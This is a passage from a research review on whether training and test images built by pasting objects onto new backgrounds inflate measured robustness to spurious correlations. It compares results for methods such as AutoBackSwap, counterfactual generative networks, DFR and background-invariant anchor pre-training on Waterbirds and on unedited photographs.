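Research on object detection, the task of locating and naming objects in a scene, provides direct evidence that pasted edges distort learning. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) set out to detect particular products, such as one brand of cereal. They cut the products out of photographs, pasted them onto random indoor scenes, trained detectors on the resulting images and tested them on photographs of real kitchens. The detectors relied on artefacts at the pasted boundaries, often instead of the products' appearance.

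To measure the damage, Dwibedi and colleagues varied only how they treated the pasted object's edge. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Treatment of the pasted edge | Score on real kitchens |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| Several treatments, mixed | 72.4 |
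| Several treatments of each scene | 73.7 |

In the last row, the detector is trained on several versions of the same scene that differ only in blending, so the look of the edges is not a useful cue. This added 7.8 points over plain pasting, and a change of background cannot explain the gain.

Poisson blending smooths the seam and adjusts the lighting, but used alone it did worse than no blending. For one product, a bag of rice, the score fell from 57.7 to 20.7. Using a variety of blending methods seems to have mattered more than smoothness, perhaps because a detector can learn to recognize the traces left by any single method.

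Adding other pasted products that the detector had to ignore raised the score further, to 76.2. With these in the scene, a pasted edge no longer meant that a target was present. Training on photographs from the kitchen dataset gave 86.3, still 10 points higher than pasted images with treated edges. Combining the photographs with the pasted images gave 88.8, so the pasted images were a useful supplement.

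The gap was smaller on a second set of real scenes that was not used to make either kind of training data. The detector trained on kitchen photographs scored 41.9, the one trained on pasted images 36.5, and the one trained on both 51.1.

The edge effect is probably weaker in Waterbirds than in object detection. A detector has to find the object, and a pasted edge shows where it is. A Waterbirds classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and both have pasted edges, so the edge can help it locate the bird but not decide the class.

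Pasting remains common in detection. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) uses the method of Dwibedi and colleagues as a strong baseline and treats blending as a setting to tune. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) reports mismatched light and colour at the edges of its pasted objects but leaves a comparison of blending methods to future work. Repeating a scene with different edges would also suit methods that recombine objects and backgrounds for classifiers, such as counterfactual generative networks and Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping.

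### Size, position and the shape of the cut-out

Pasting an object also means choosing its size and position. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured the effect of both with the Hard-Spurious-ImageNet dataset. They removed the object from each ImageNet photograph, filled the hole, and pasted a resized object into the centre or the top right corner. Some objects went back onto their own background and others onto a random one. Those returned to their own background serve as a control, because they went through the same cutting, resizing and pasting as the others.

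The table shows the results for ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the five networks on this test, with the object in the centre of an image 224 pixels wide. Its accuracy on the unedited photographs is 85.9%.

| Object size in pixels | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 |
| 84 × 84 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 |
| 56 × 56 | 59.6% | 20.1% | 39.5 |

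Shrinking and pasting alone lower the score by 6 points at the largest size and 26 at the smallest. The effect of a random background more than triples over the same range. Position matters less. Moving the object to the corner of its own background lowers the score by 3 to 10 points.

A benchmark's estimate of how much classifiers rely on the background therefore depends on the object size its designers chose. In UrbanCars, for example, the car and the second object have the same proportions as the largest and smallest sizes here. With smaller cars, the same classifiers would probably seem to rely more on the background.

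The results also depend on how the object is cut out. The figures above come from rectangular cut-outs, which include some of the object's original surroundings. Fatima and colleagues repeated the test with masks from a segmentation network. At the largest size, accuracy fell to 67.8% on the object's own background and 42.9% on a random one, which doubled the difference to 24.9 points. At the smallest size, the difference shrank from 39.5 to 32.2 points. The masks were often poor for small, thin objects such as insects, and the rectangles may have helped by keeping some familiar context. Neither version is the right one, but the estimate doesn't measure the effect of the background alone, since the choice of cut-out can double it.

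Fatima and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images made the same way as the test images. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hardest groups, those with the two smaller sizes and random backgrounds, from 16.5% to 57.6%, although only a tenth of the fine-tuning images came from those groups. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, reached 59.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on images like those in the test, and reweighting added little. The network may have learned to ignore backgrounds, recognise small objects or cope with pasted rectangles, but this comparison does not show which.

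### Models that never trained on Waterbirds

Researchers can test multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on Waterbirds without training them on its images. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) warn in *SpurLens* that these models may make mistakes on Waterbirds because its synthetic pictures are unlike their usual inputs, not because of spurious correlations. They still tested three small open models, after giving each the list of birds that count as waterbirds.

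| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All three models do worse on both kinds of bird when the background is unusual for that bird. Hosseini and colleagues interpret these differences as a sign of remaining spurious correlations, which seems mostly right. Every test picture is a composite, so a general difficulty with composites should lower the scores in all four columns. It would not by itself make Qwen 32 points worse on landbirds over water than over land. Pasted edges that are more visible on some backgrounds could contribute, but they are unlikely to account for a difference this large.

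The warning applies more strongly to the overall level of accuracy. Llama's 70.9% accuracy for landbirds on land, where the background favours the right answer, could reflect unfamiliar images, trouble telling bird species apart or a tendency to answer "yes". Comparing this with its accuracy on the unedited CUB photographs of the same birds would help separate these explanations.

Such models also have no chance to learn the benchmark's labelling errors. If about 6% of the birds labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, a model that identified every species correctly would score about 94% on waterbirds, roughly what Qwen and Llama score on them when the background is water.

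### Changing the test to remove the resemblance

Researchers can also measure how much of a remedy's gain comes from its similarity to a test by building a second test without that similarity. Mintun and colleagues did this for image corruptions such as blur and noise. Their work doesn't involve backgrounds, so it supports the case about pasting only by analogy, but it gives an idea of how much of a gain can disappear.

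Their measure of resemblance, which looks at a scheme's closest output, works as follows. For any transformation *t* of an image, let *F(t)* be the average change it causes in the internal features of a trained network. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

min over *a* of ‖ *F(a)* − average of *F(c)* ‖

where *a* runs over 100,000 random samples from the scheme and *c* over samples of the corruption. Distance between the two averages predicts error poorly, because a scheme that only occasionally resembles the corruption can still help.

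For the new test, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like the old ones, again judging by a network's features. They adjusted the severity so that a network with ordinary training would do about equally well on both sets. The table gives error rates on ImageNet for some of the augmentation methods they tested.

| Augmentation | Error, old set | Error, new set | Gain, old set | Gain, new set |
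|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed almost equally well on the old set, but on the new one AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept 13%. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and the old set contains several kinds of noise. AugMix combines many different transformations, so it is more likely to produce something similar to a corruption that nobody planned for.

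The new set does not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, and four of them did as well or better on it.

If pasting works the same way, remedies with the same Waterbirds score could keep very different shares of their gains on another test. Checking this would require a second set of bird images with the same groups, built by a different method.

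### What the designs isolate

Each comparison changes something specific, but most leave other differences mixed in.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What remains mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Same against Mixed-Rand | The class of the background | Edges that show more on some backgrounds |
| Training on Original against training on Mixed-Same | Pasting in the training images | Poor outlines, misplaced objects, changed scenes |
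| Plain edges against varied edges | The look of the edge in training | Finding the object and recognising it |
| Own background against random background | The background, at a given size | Old surroundings inside the cut-out |

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the clean split between object and scene. Better blending changes the seam and sometimes the colours, but it cannot, for example, put the new scene's reeds in front of a pasted heron.

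The share *s* of a remedy's gain that comes from features of the bird itself is also unknown for Waterbirds. The results on ImageNet-9 suggest it is well above zero, since a network trained on random backgrounds still recognised most objects in photographs. But those photographs mostly show objects in their usual surroundings, where a network that relies on the background also does well. A direct estimate would require four training sets, combining usual or random backgrounds with plain or varied edges, and a test on unedited photographs of birds in unusual places.

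## Gains when training and test images are both pasted

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried several ways of changing the backgrounds of training images. They left background swapping out of their comparison on ImageNet-9 because the test images are made the same way, which they thought would give swapping "an unfair advantage". Other researchers have trained on images with swapped backgrounds and evaluated on similar tests. Their gains vary widely, which gives some idea of how much the resemblance between training and test images matters.

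### Erasing the object or changing its surroundings

The method of Chang and colleagues needs a mask of the object, or a box around it, and makes two kinds of extra training image. A factual image keeps the object and its label but replaces the background. A counterfactual image keeps the background, erases the object and fills the hole, and the network learns that the old label no longer applies. If P(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label *y* for image *x*, and x_f and x_c are the factual and counterfactual versions, the loss is

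−log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_f) − log(1 − P(y | x_c))

The last term is small when the network gives the old label a low probability. Waterbirds has only two labels, so "not a waterbird" means "landbird", and the network learns to call an empty lake a landbird and the same lake with a pelican on it a waterbird. Because the lake now appears with both labels, the network has to use the pelican to tell them apart, and it can learn this without a picture of a waterbird on land.

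Chang and colleagues split the Waterbirds test into images with the usual background for the bird and images with the unusual one.

| Extra training images | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Birds on random noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Birds erased, hole filled by an image generator | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| Both, plus a saliency penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% |

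The saliency penalty increases the training loss when pixels outside the object affect the network's output. The last column gives accuracy on both rare groups combined, so it can't be lower than worst-group accuracy and is usually higher.

Erasing birds gained 9.5 points by itself, although none of those images shows a bird on a new scene. A method can therefore gain a lot on Waterbirds without copying the step that produced the test's counterexamples. This is evidence against the view that all such gains come from building the training and test images the same way.

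On ImageNet-9, though, an artefact of the editing seems to have lowered accuracy on pasted images with almost no effect on photographs. One of Chang and colleagues' variants filled the hole with tiles copied from the rest of the photograph, which is also how Xiao and colleagues made the test backgrounds. Accuracy on unedited photographs barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.9%, but accuracy on Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the object's own class, fell from 71.0% to 58.8%. The network may have learned to treat tiles as evidence against the class the scene suggests. That would lower accuracy most on Mixed-Same, where the scene suggests the right class, and the drop on Mixed-Rand was indeed smaller, at 5.0 points. Chang and colleagues say only that natural-looking fills tend to work best.

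A network can also score higher on mixed images without relying much less on backgrounds. Training on objects placed on shuffled pixels raised accuracy by 5.6 points on Mixed-Rand, but also by 2.8 on Mixed-Same and 1.5 on the photographs. Chang and colleagues measured reliance more directly by giving an object the background of another class and recording how much the probability of the background's class rose. It rose by 10.1 points under standard training, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with erased objects. Shuffling backgrounds gave higher accuracy than erasing objects but reduced reliance less. Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra images also taught the network more about the objects.

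Saliency maps, which show which pixels affect a network's output, did not predict accuracy well. On Waterbirds, a very strong saliency penalty concentrated the maps on the bird more than any other method in the comparison did, yet accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell to 72.4%.

Chang and colleagues also tested models on unedited photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at locations absent from training. Guessing would give an AUC of 50. Standard training reached 70.2 and background swapping reached 70.8, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The best combination of factual and counterfactual images reached 72.3, and the saliency penalty alone reached 72.2. On Waterbirds, the penalty alone had gained 1.5 points, while the best combination without the penalty had gained 13.5.

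The large advantage of altered images over the penalty did not reappear on photographs. The gains of 13.5 and 2 points aren't directly comparable, though, because the metrics differ and a new camera location doesn't reverse the link between background and label the way the unusual backgrounds in Waterbirds do.

### Assembling images from generated parts

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, generated every part of their extra images, using separate generators for the object's shape, its texture and the background. All three generators start from BigGAN, a network that can generate pictures of any ImageNet class. A fixed final step uses the Waterbirds compositing formula to combine their outputs, with the generated shape as the mask.

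During training, the composite must resemble the image that the original BigGAN produces from the same random input and class. Further loss terms keep the three parts separate. The mask must consist almost entirely of zeros and ones, and the texture must match a grid of small patches from inside the object. For the background, another term minimises the area that a pretrained detector marks as a conspicuous object, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears.

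After training, the system can generate images that use a different class for each part, such as a rabbit's shape with a cabbage's texture in a valley. The classifier learns from equal numbers of photographs and these generated images. It has separate outputs for the shape, texture and background classes, and averages them when it classifies a photograph.

Sauer and Geiger tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9:

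| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap between mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and generated images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

The gap falls by more than half, but 2.8 of the 4.0 points come from lower accuracy on Mixed-Same. A classifier that stops using helpful backgrounds would be expected to lose some accuracy there. Where backgrounds mislead, accuracy rises by only 1.2 points, or about 49 of 4,050 images.

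Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their generated training data resembles the test data. Comparing their method with direct training on Mixed-Rand, they write, "We can generate unlimited data of this type". They attribute the remaining gap partly to differences between generated and real images. Constructing the training images in the same way as the test images evidently helped little when the two looked so different.

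The gains were much larger on coloured versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Colour or texture indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The generator can produce digits much like those in the test, and using its images raised accuracy from 35.9% to 95.1% on the simplest version and from 10.1% to 85.7% on the hardest. Images from an ordinary generator, which kept the link between digit and colour or texture, gave 40.7% and 10.4%. This fits the idea that gains grow as training images resemble the test images more closely, but the digit classifiers also started with much lower accuracy and had more room to improve.

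Two replication attempts leave the ImageNet-9 result unsettled. Both used a subset of about 35,000 ImageNet images, because the full dataset needed too much computing power. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, got 68.3% on Mixed-Rand and a gap of 4.9 points. They compared these results with those of networks trained on all of ImageNet, so the effect of the generated images is unclear. They also found the ImageNet composites "highly unrealistic".

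Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, did train a baseline on the subset. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose from 7.65% to 12.35%, but random guessing among nine classes would give 11.1%, and they considered the scores too low to support a conclusion.

### AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds

AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer's version of background swapping, starts by training a small network to detect birds. One person spent just over four hours on 287 training images, marking which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained part of the bird. The network learned from these labels to mark the bird in the remaining images.

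The program then applies two thresholds to the detector's output. It uses a strict one to select the bird with little of the old background, and a looser one to remove the bird from the scene without leaving any of it behind. AOT-GAN, a network for filling holes in pictures, then fills the gap.

The program chooses a scene for each pasted bird by picking one of the two classes at random and taking a background from an image of that class. This needs no scene labels, since the class almost always indicates the scene in the training data.

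The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, and the information each method needs beyond ordinary class labels.

| Method | Extra information | Full training set | No counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Standard training, heavy augmentation | None | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Group-balanced images | 90.7% | 15.1% |
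| Automatic reweighting (AFR) | None | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Feature alignment (CORAL) | Group labels | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | Exact masks for all images | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Coarse masks for 287 images | 93.0% | 92.2% |

When the training set has no counterexamples, AutoBackSwap is 13.1 points ahead of the method of Chang and colleagues and far ahead of the others. The other five remedies do worse than standard training. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains the last layer on balanced groups, but with only two groups left, this only balances the classes and does not push the layer to give less weight to water.

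With counterexamples, AutoBackSwap leads DFR by only 2.3 points in worst-group accuracy, a difference that is hard to interpret if the test set still contains the mislabelled landbirds. The method of Chang and colleagues, also with counterexamples, has slightly higher plain accuracy than AutoBackSwap, 95.7% against 95.0%.

The heavy augmentation included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels. Without counterexamples, this augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy by more than half. Pasting evidently helps only if the pasted images break the link between background and label.

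Chang and colleagues' method had better masks and more of them, so access to masks can't explain AutoBackSwap's lead over it. Shared construction would predict the lead, since AutoBackSwap's images look more like the test images, with whole birds on photographic scenes. But the lead could also come from other differences between the methods. AutoBackSwap moves and resizes the birds, which Roder and Schweighofer found helpful, while the older method has to balance three loss terms.

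AutoBackSwap's lead grew to 44.3 points when Roder and Schweighofer replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a different type of network. AutoBackSwap still reached 89.8% without counterexamples, but Chang and colleagues' method fell to 45.5%. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune any method for the new network, so Chang and colleagues' method may have suffered more from unsuitable settings.

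### How little realism the test demands

Roder and Schweighofer also tested degraded versions of AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds, replacing the generated filling with scrambled pixels, scrambled patches or a single average colour. Part of the filled area can remain visible beside the new bird, which may be smaller than the old one or in a different place. Worst-group accuracy still fell by only about two points. It fell somewhat further when the filling was plain grey or random noise.

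Errors in the masks mattered more. In one version, the detector's labels marked a square as bird if it contained even one pixel of bird. The cut-outs therefore included some of their original background, but accuracy fell very little. In another, a square was marked as bird only if bird filled it completely, and accuracy dropped sharply. Coarser grids, with 8 or 4 squares to a side, also reduced accuracy substantially.

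A mask that keeps only completely filled squares tends to lose bills, legs and tails, which help to tell a heron from a crow. The drop is therefore some evidence that the classifier uses features of the bird itself. But the mask can also leave parts of the old bird in the scene, where they may conflict with the new label, and it produces clipped birds for training while the test birds are whole. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes of the drop.

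Crude filling hurts results only slightly, for two possible reasons. One is that a classifier that has learned to recognise birds doesn't need a realistic lake. The other is that Waterbirds would show little benefit from training with a realistic lake, because the scene doesn't affect how the bird looks in its test images. A method that reproduced the scene's effects on the bird might do better on photographs without scoring higher on Waterbirds. For this benchmark, it makes sense for Roder and Schweighofer to prefer a fast hole-filling network to slower diffusion models, whose results often look slightly better.

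### Generated dogs and vehicles

The images in AutoBackSwap's other two benchmarks are AI-generated. Spawrious shows four dog breeds against six types of background. In its one-to-one tests, each breed has one main background in training, plus one that all breeds share, and the pairing of breeds and backgrounds changes at test time. In its many-to-many tests, each breed has two backgrounds in training, and breeds swap backgrounds at test time. Spurious Vehicles, which Roder and Schweighofer made with FLUX.1, applies the many-to-many design to four types of vehicle.

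The table gives worst-group accuracy. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified the dogs without any training on the benchmark.

| Test | Standard training | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
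| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 79.9% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | |

The generator draws each dog together with its surroundings, so these test images have no pasted outline. AutoBackSwap still trains on pasted images, yet it beats standard training by more than 16 points on average across the six dog tests. A classifier that depended on pasted edges could not do this, so at least part of what networks learn from swapped backgrounds carries over to generated images without pasting. These tests don't show whether it also carries over to photographs.

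AutoBackSwap leads the method of Chang and colleagues by 13.1 points on Waterbirds without counterexamples, where the training and test images are both pasted, but the lead nearly disappears on the two generated datasets. It averages less than one point on the dogs, and AutoBackSwap is 0.3 points behind on the vehicles. Pasting both the training and test images would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness of the older method that happens to affect Waterbirds. Two generated datasets are not enough to decide between these explanations.

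Better masks still help. With exact masks in place of the detector's, AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% on Spurious Vehicles.

CLIP's results are a reason not to treat these benchmarks as interchangeable. It beats every trained method on three of the six dog tests but reaches only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer point out that pictures of dogs are common in such models' training data. The odd look of composites may also contribute to the gap, as may the words "landbird" and "waterbird", which are much less familiar than breed names. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, got 70.6% on Waterbirds when told to ignore the background.

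### Masks in place of counterexamples

Comparing AutoBackSwap with DFR on a training set without counterexamples looks unfair, because AutoBackSwap gets the information it needs and DFR does not. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and their experiments show how much that information matters. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on several versions of Waterbirds, then measured its worst-group accuracy on ordinary composites and on birds against a plain grey background.

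| Training images | Tested on composites | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Composites, 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94% |
| Composites, 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Composites, no correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without counterexamples recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had learned what the birds look like but gave too much weight to the background when there was one. DFR can correct those weights with a few balanced images. With such data, it raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55% in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). The 15.1% in Roder and Schweighofer's table therefore reflects the missing counterexamples much more than the quality of the features DFR works with.

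DFR may not need features learned from pasted images. According to *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), a network trained only on ImageNet gets about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after its last layer is retrained. Features learned from photographs can therefore work well on composites, although the last layer still had to learn from pasted birds.

The grey-bird results also help to estimate what masks contribute. Training on grey birds, which requires a mask for every bird but no new scenes, gave 75.2% on composites. That is about twice the score from training at 100% correlation, and close to the 79.1% that Chang and colleagues' method achieved with exact masks. Training on balanced composites gave 91.9%, close to AutoBackSwap's 92.2%. The figures come from different papers with different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that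 masks alone could provide more than half of AutoBackSwap's gain over standard training, and that the rest comes from showing the network birds on scenes like those in the test.

A fairer comparison would give the competing methods the same masks. DFR, for example, could retrain its last layer on swapped images. The comparison would also include methods that get outside information in another form. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) uses words instead of hand-made masks to direct a network's attention to the bird, and includes a test on Waterbirds at 100% correlation. Roder and Schweighofer's comparison has no trained method of this kind.

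The process did use some counterexamples. Roder and Schweighofer chose every method's settings on the full version of Waterbirds, partly by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and reused them for the harder version. Half of that validation set consists of counterexamples, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out that methods that train on it can improve without explicitly balancing the groups. Tuning on it helps less than training on it, and all the methods were tuned this way, but someone with no counterexamples would have to choose settings without this help.

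The comparison still fairly answers a practical question. If every waterbird in a collection is on water, no amount of labelling will produce one on land, but anyone can mark birds on a grid. Roder and Schweighofer show that four hours of marking can replace the missing counterexamples when the test images are composites. Their results don't show that AutoBackSwap is the best way to use masks, or how much of its 58.8-point gain on Waterbirds would remain on photographs of real birds in unusual places.

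Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a test on unedited photographs. Roder and Schweighofer warn that, in safety-critical uses, training on unrealistic composites could cause failures that their benchmarks do not reveal.

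## The same models tested on pasted images and on photographs

Zaazou and Thomas tested their encoders on both Waterbirds and unedited photographs. Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), learns only from pasted images, so the results on photographs give some idea of how much of its gain carries over to images without pasting.

### Averaging out the background

BAP changes the image encoder of a vision-language model, a model that learns from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Zaazou and Thomas used CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and a simple classifier can then label the image from that vector alone.

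The method relies on a regularity in these vectors. If v_fg is the contribution of the object and v_bg that of the scene, the vector for the whole image is roughly their sum:

z ≈ v_fg + v_bg

Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 composites. They compared each model's vector for a composite with the sum of its vectors for the object and the scene, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for two networks of similar design trained on ImageNet labels. The sum may approximate a photograph's vector less closely, because in a photograph the scene also affects how the object looks.

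In the first phase of BAP, a program pastes one bird onto K random scenes b₁ to b_K. The original encoder f* turns each composite into a vector of length 1. The average of these vectors, rescaled to length 1, is the bird's anchor *a*:

z̄ = (1/K) · Σ f*(C(bird, b_k))

a = z̄ / ‖z̄‖

Here C is the pasting step. Every composite contains the bird, so its contribution stays at full strength in the average. The scenes differ, so their contributions approach the mean of all scenes, which is the same for every bird and can't help separate the classes. Zaazou and Thomas, who used K = 10, confirmed by measurement that the random remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

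The second phase trains a copy of the encoder, f, to give the bird's anchor on any background. The program pastes each bird onto five new scenes, and the loss for each composite x is

1 − (f(x) · a) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖a‖)

which is zero when f(x) and *a* point the same way. The loss contains no class label.

BAP takes its birds from CUB and its scenes from 50 categories of Places, the same two collections that Waterbirds uses. BAP's program scales each bird to between 60% and 80% of the image, blurs its edge slightly and centres it, whereas Waterbirds keeps each bird where it was in the original photograph.

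Filtering out the validation and test birds leaves only the 4,795 Waterbirds training birds. BAP therefore pre-trains the encoder on new scenes but no new birds, much like background swapping. Zaazou and Thomas don't describe a similar filter for scenes, and *ocean* is among their categories, so some test scenes may have appeared in pre-training. This probably matters little, because the program chose scenes without regard to the bird's class.

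### A control trained on the same pasted images

After pre-training, Zaazou and Thomas froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on Waterbirds. The extra pasted birds alone might improve the score, so they also trained a control encoder on the same composites, with the same amount of computing, to predict ordinary labels instead of anchors. The control had an advantage on Waterbirds because the test used the same labels.

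The table gives worst-group accuracy when the classifier's training set has no counterexamples.

| Encoder | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Native (no extra training) | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Control | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 91.8% | 92.7% |

With CLIP, BAP gains 67.3 points over the native encoder and the control gains 46.9. With SigLIP 2, the gains are 70.8 and 54.9. Extra training on labelled composites is therefore enough to produce 70% to 78% of BAP's gain. The rest must come from how BAP trains on the composites, but shared construction could still contribute to it, because BAP might make better use of whatever composites have in common.

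The size of this remainder depends on the starting encoder. Zaazou and Thomas repeated the experiment with four versions of CLIP, each trained on a different collection of pictures. BAP stayed between 91.1% and 92.2%, while the control ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%. With OpenAI's version of CLIP, BAP led the control by less than four points.

Counterexamples made almost no difference to BAP or to Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping. On the usual version of Waterbirds, with 5% counterexamples, BAP reached 92.1% with CLIP, slightly above the 91.3% from last-layer retraining (DFR).

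Zaazou and Thomas also measured how far the encoder's output moves when the background changes. They took the birds of one class on land, then put the same birds on water. Their index is the distance between the two average vectors divided by the spread of the individual vectors:

‖μ_land − μ_water‖ / √(σ²_land + σ²_water)

For CLIP, the index was 30.4 with the native encoder, 9.8 with the control and 2.2 with BAP. Here too, the control alone produced most of the drop. Computing the index requires images of the same birds on two backgrounds, which is easy with composites and nearly impossible with photographs.

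In a second pasted test, the training images show all the men on construction sites or excavations and all the women in kitchens. The test images show men and women equally often in both settings. Worst-group accuracy with CLIP was 5.3% for the native encoder, 64.6% for the control and 74.7% for BAP. The scenes used to make the anchors came from separate categories, such as coasts and classrooms, so BAP can gain a lot without training on the kinds of scene in the test, although the people in both sets of images are still cut-outs.

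### The bird encoders on real birds

Zaazou and Thomas took their photographs of birds from CounterAnimal, a collection of unedited pictures of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. They chose two pairs of similar-looking birds: brambling versus bulbul, and ptarmigan versus prairie-chicken. They used the same pre-training as for Waterbirds.

They again trained a linear classifier without counterexamples, this time on photographs. Each species appeared in only one kind of surroundings, for example one on snow and the other on grass. They tested the classifier on photographs with the surroundings exchanged and on a fifth of the original photographs, which they had held back from training.

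BAP improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the native encoders on both pairs. None of these test images had a pasted edge, so the gain can't come from recognising one. At least part of what BAP learns from composites therefore helps on photographs.

Gains close to 10 points would be far smaller than the 67 to 71 points on Waterbirds. Their ratio wouldn't give *s*, the share of a gain that comes from the bird's own features, because the tests differ in more than pasting. Telling a ptarmigan from a prairie-chicken is harder than telling a pelican from a sparrow, and the two tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. The background may also mislead a classifier less in one test than in the other.

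The control did worse than BAP here as well. With CLIP, its worst-group accuracy was 70.4% on bramblings and bulbuls and 43.9% on ptarmigans and prairie-chickens. Zaazou and Thomas take BAP's lead as evidence that the anchors produce robustness that more data alone does not. But they used the same pre-training as for Waterbirds, where the control learns to separate landbirds from waterbirds. All four species are landbirds, so this training did not teach the control to tell them apart and may have taught it to treat them alike. The labels that helped the control on Waterbirds probably lowered its accuracy on the photographs. A control trained on the names of CUB's 200 species would give a fairer comparison.

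### The same encoders without a trained classifier

Vision-language models can also classify an image without a trained classifier, by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names. This zero-shot test does not use the correlated training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Test | Images | Model | Native | BAP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pasted | SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 59.1% | 8.2 |
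| Brambling or bulbul | Photographs | SigLIP 2 | 36.3% | 56.7% | 20.4 |
| Car or bus | Photographs | SigLIP 2 | 61.7% | 71.3% | 9.6 |
| Waterbirds | Pasted | CLIP, ConvNeXt version | 47.2% | 71.6% | 24.4 |
| Car or truck | Photographs | CLIP, ConvNeXt version | 56.5% | 63.1% | 6.6 |

The first two rows are the closest comparison because they use the same model and the same kind of pre-training. SigLIP 2 gained more than twice as much on photographs of bramblings and bulbuls as on Waterbirds. If BAP's benefits came only from how composites look, the gain on photographs should have been close to zero.

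This is only one pair of species, though, and the class names may have limited the Waterbirds result. SigLIP 2's average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.4% to 88.7%, about twice the percentage-point rise in its worst group. The word "waterbird" is rare in captions, so the model may link the word poorly to some of the birds even when it ignores the background.

With CLIP, the gain was larger on Waterbirds than on cars and trucks, but these tests differ in the objects shown as well as the type of image. Birds are the only subject Zaazou and Thomas tested in both types of image. They did not test vehicles in pasted images or people in photographs.

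### Vehicles left out of pre-training

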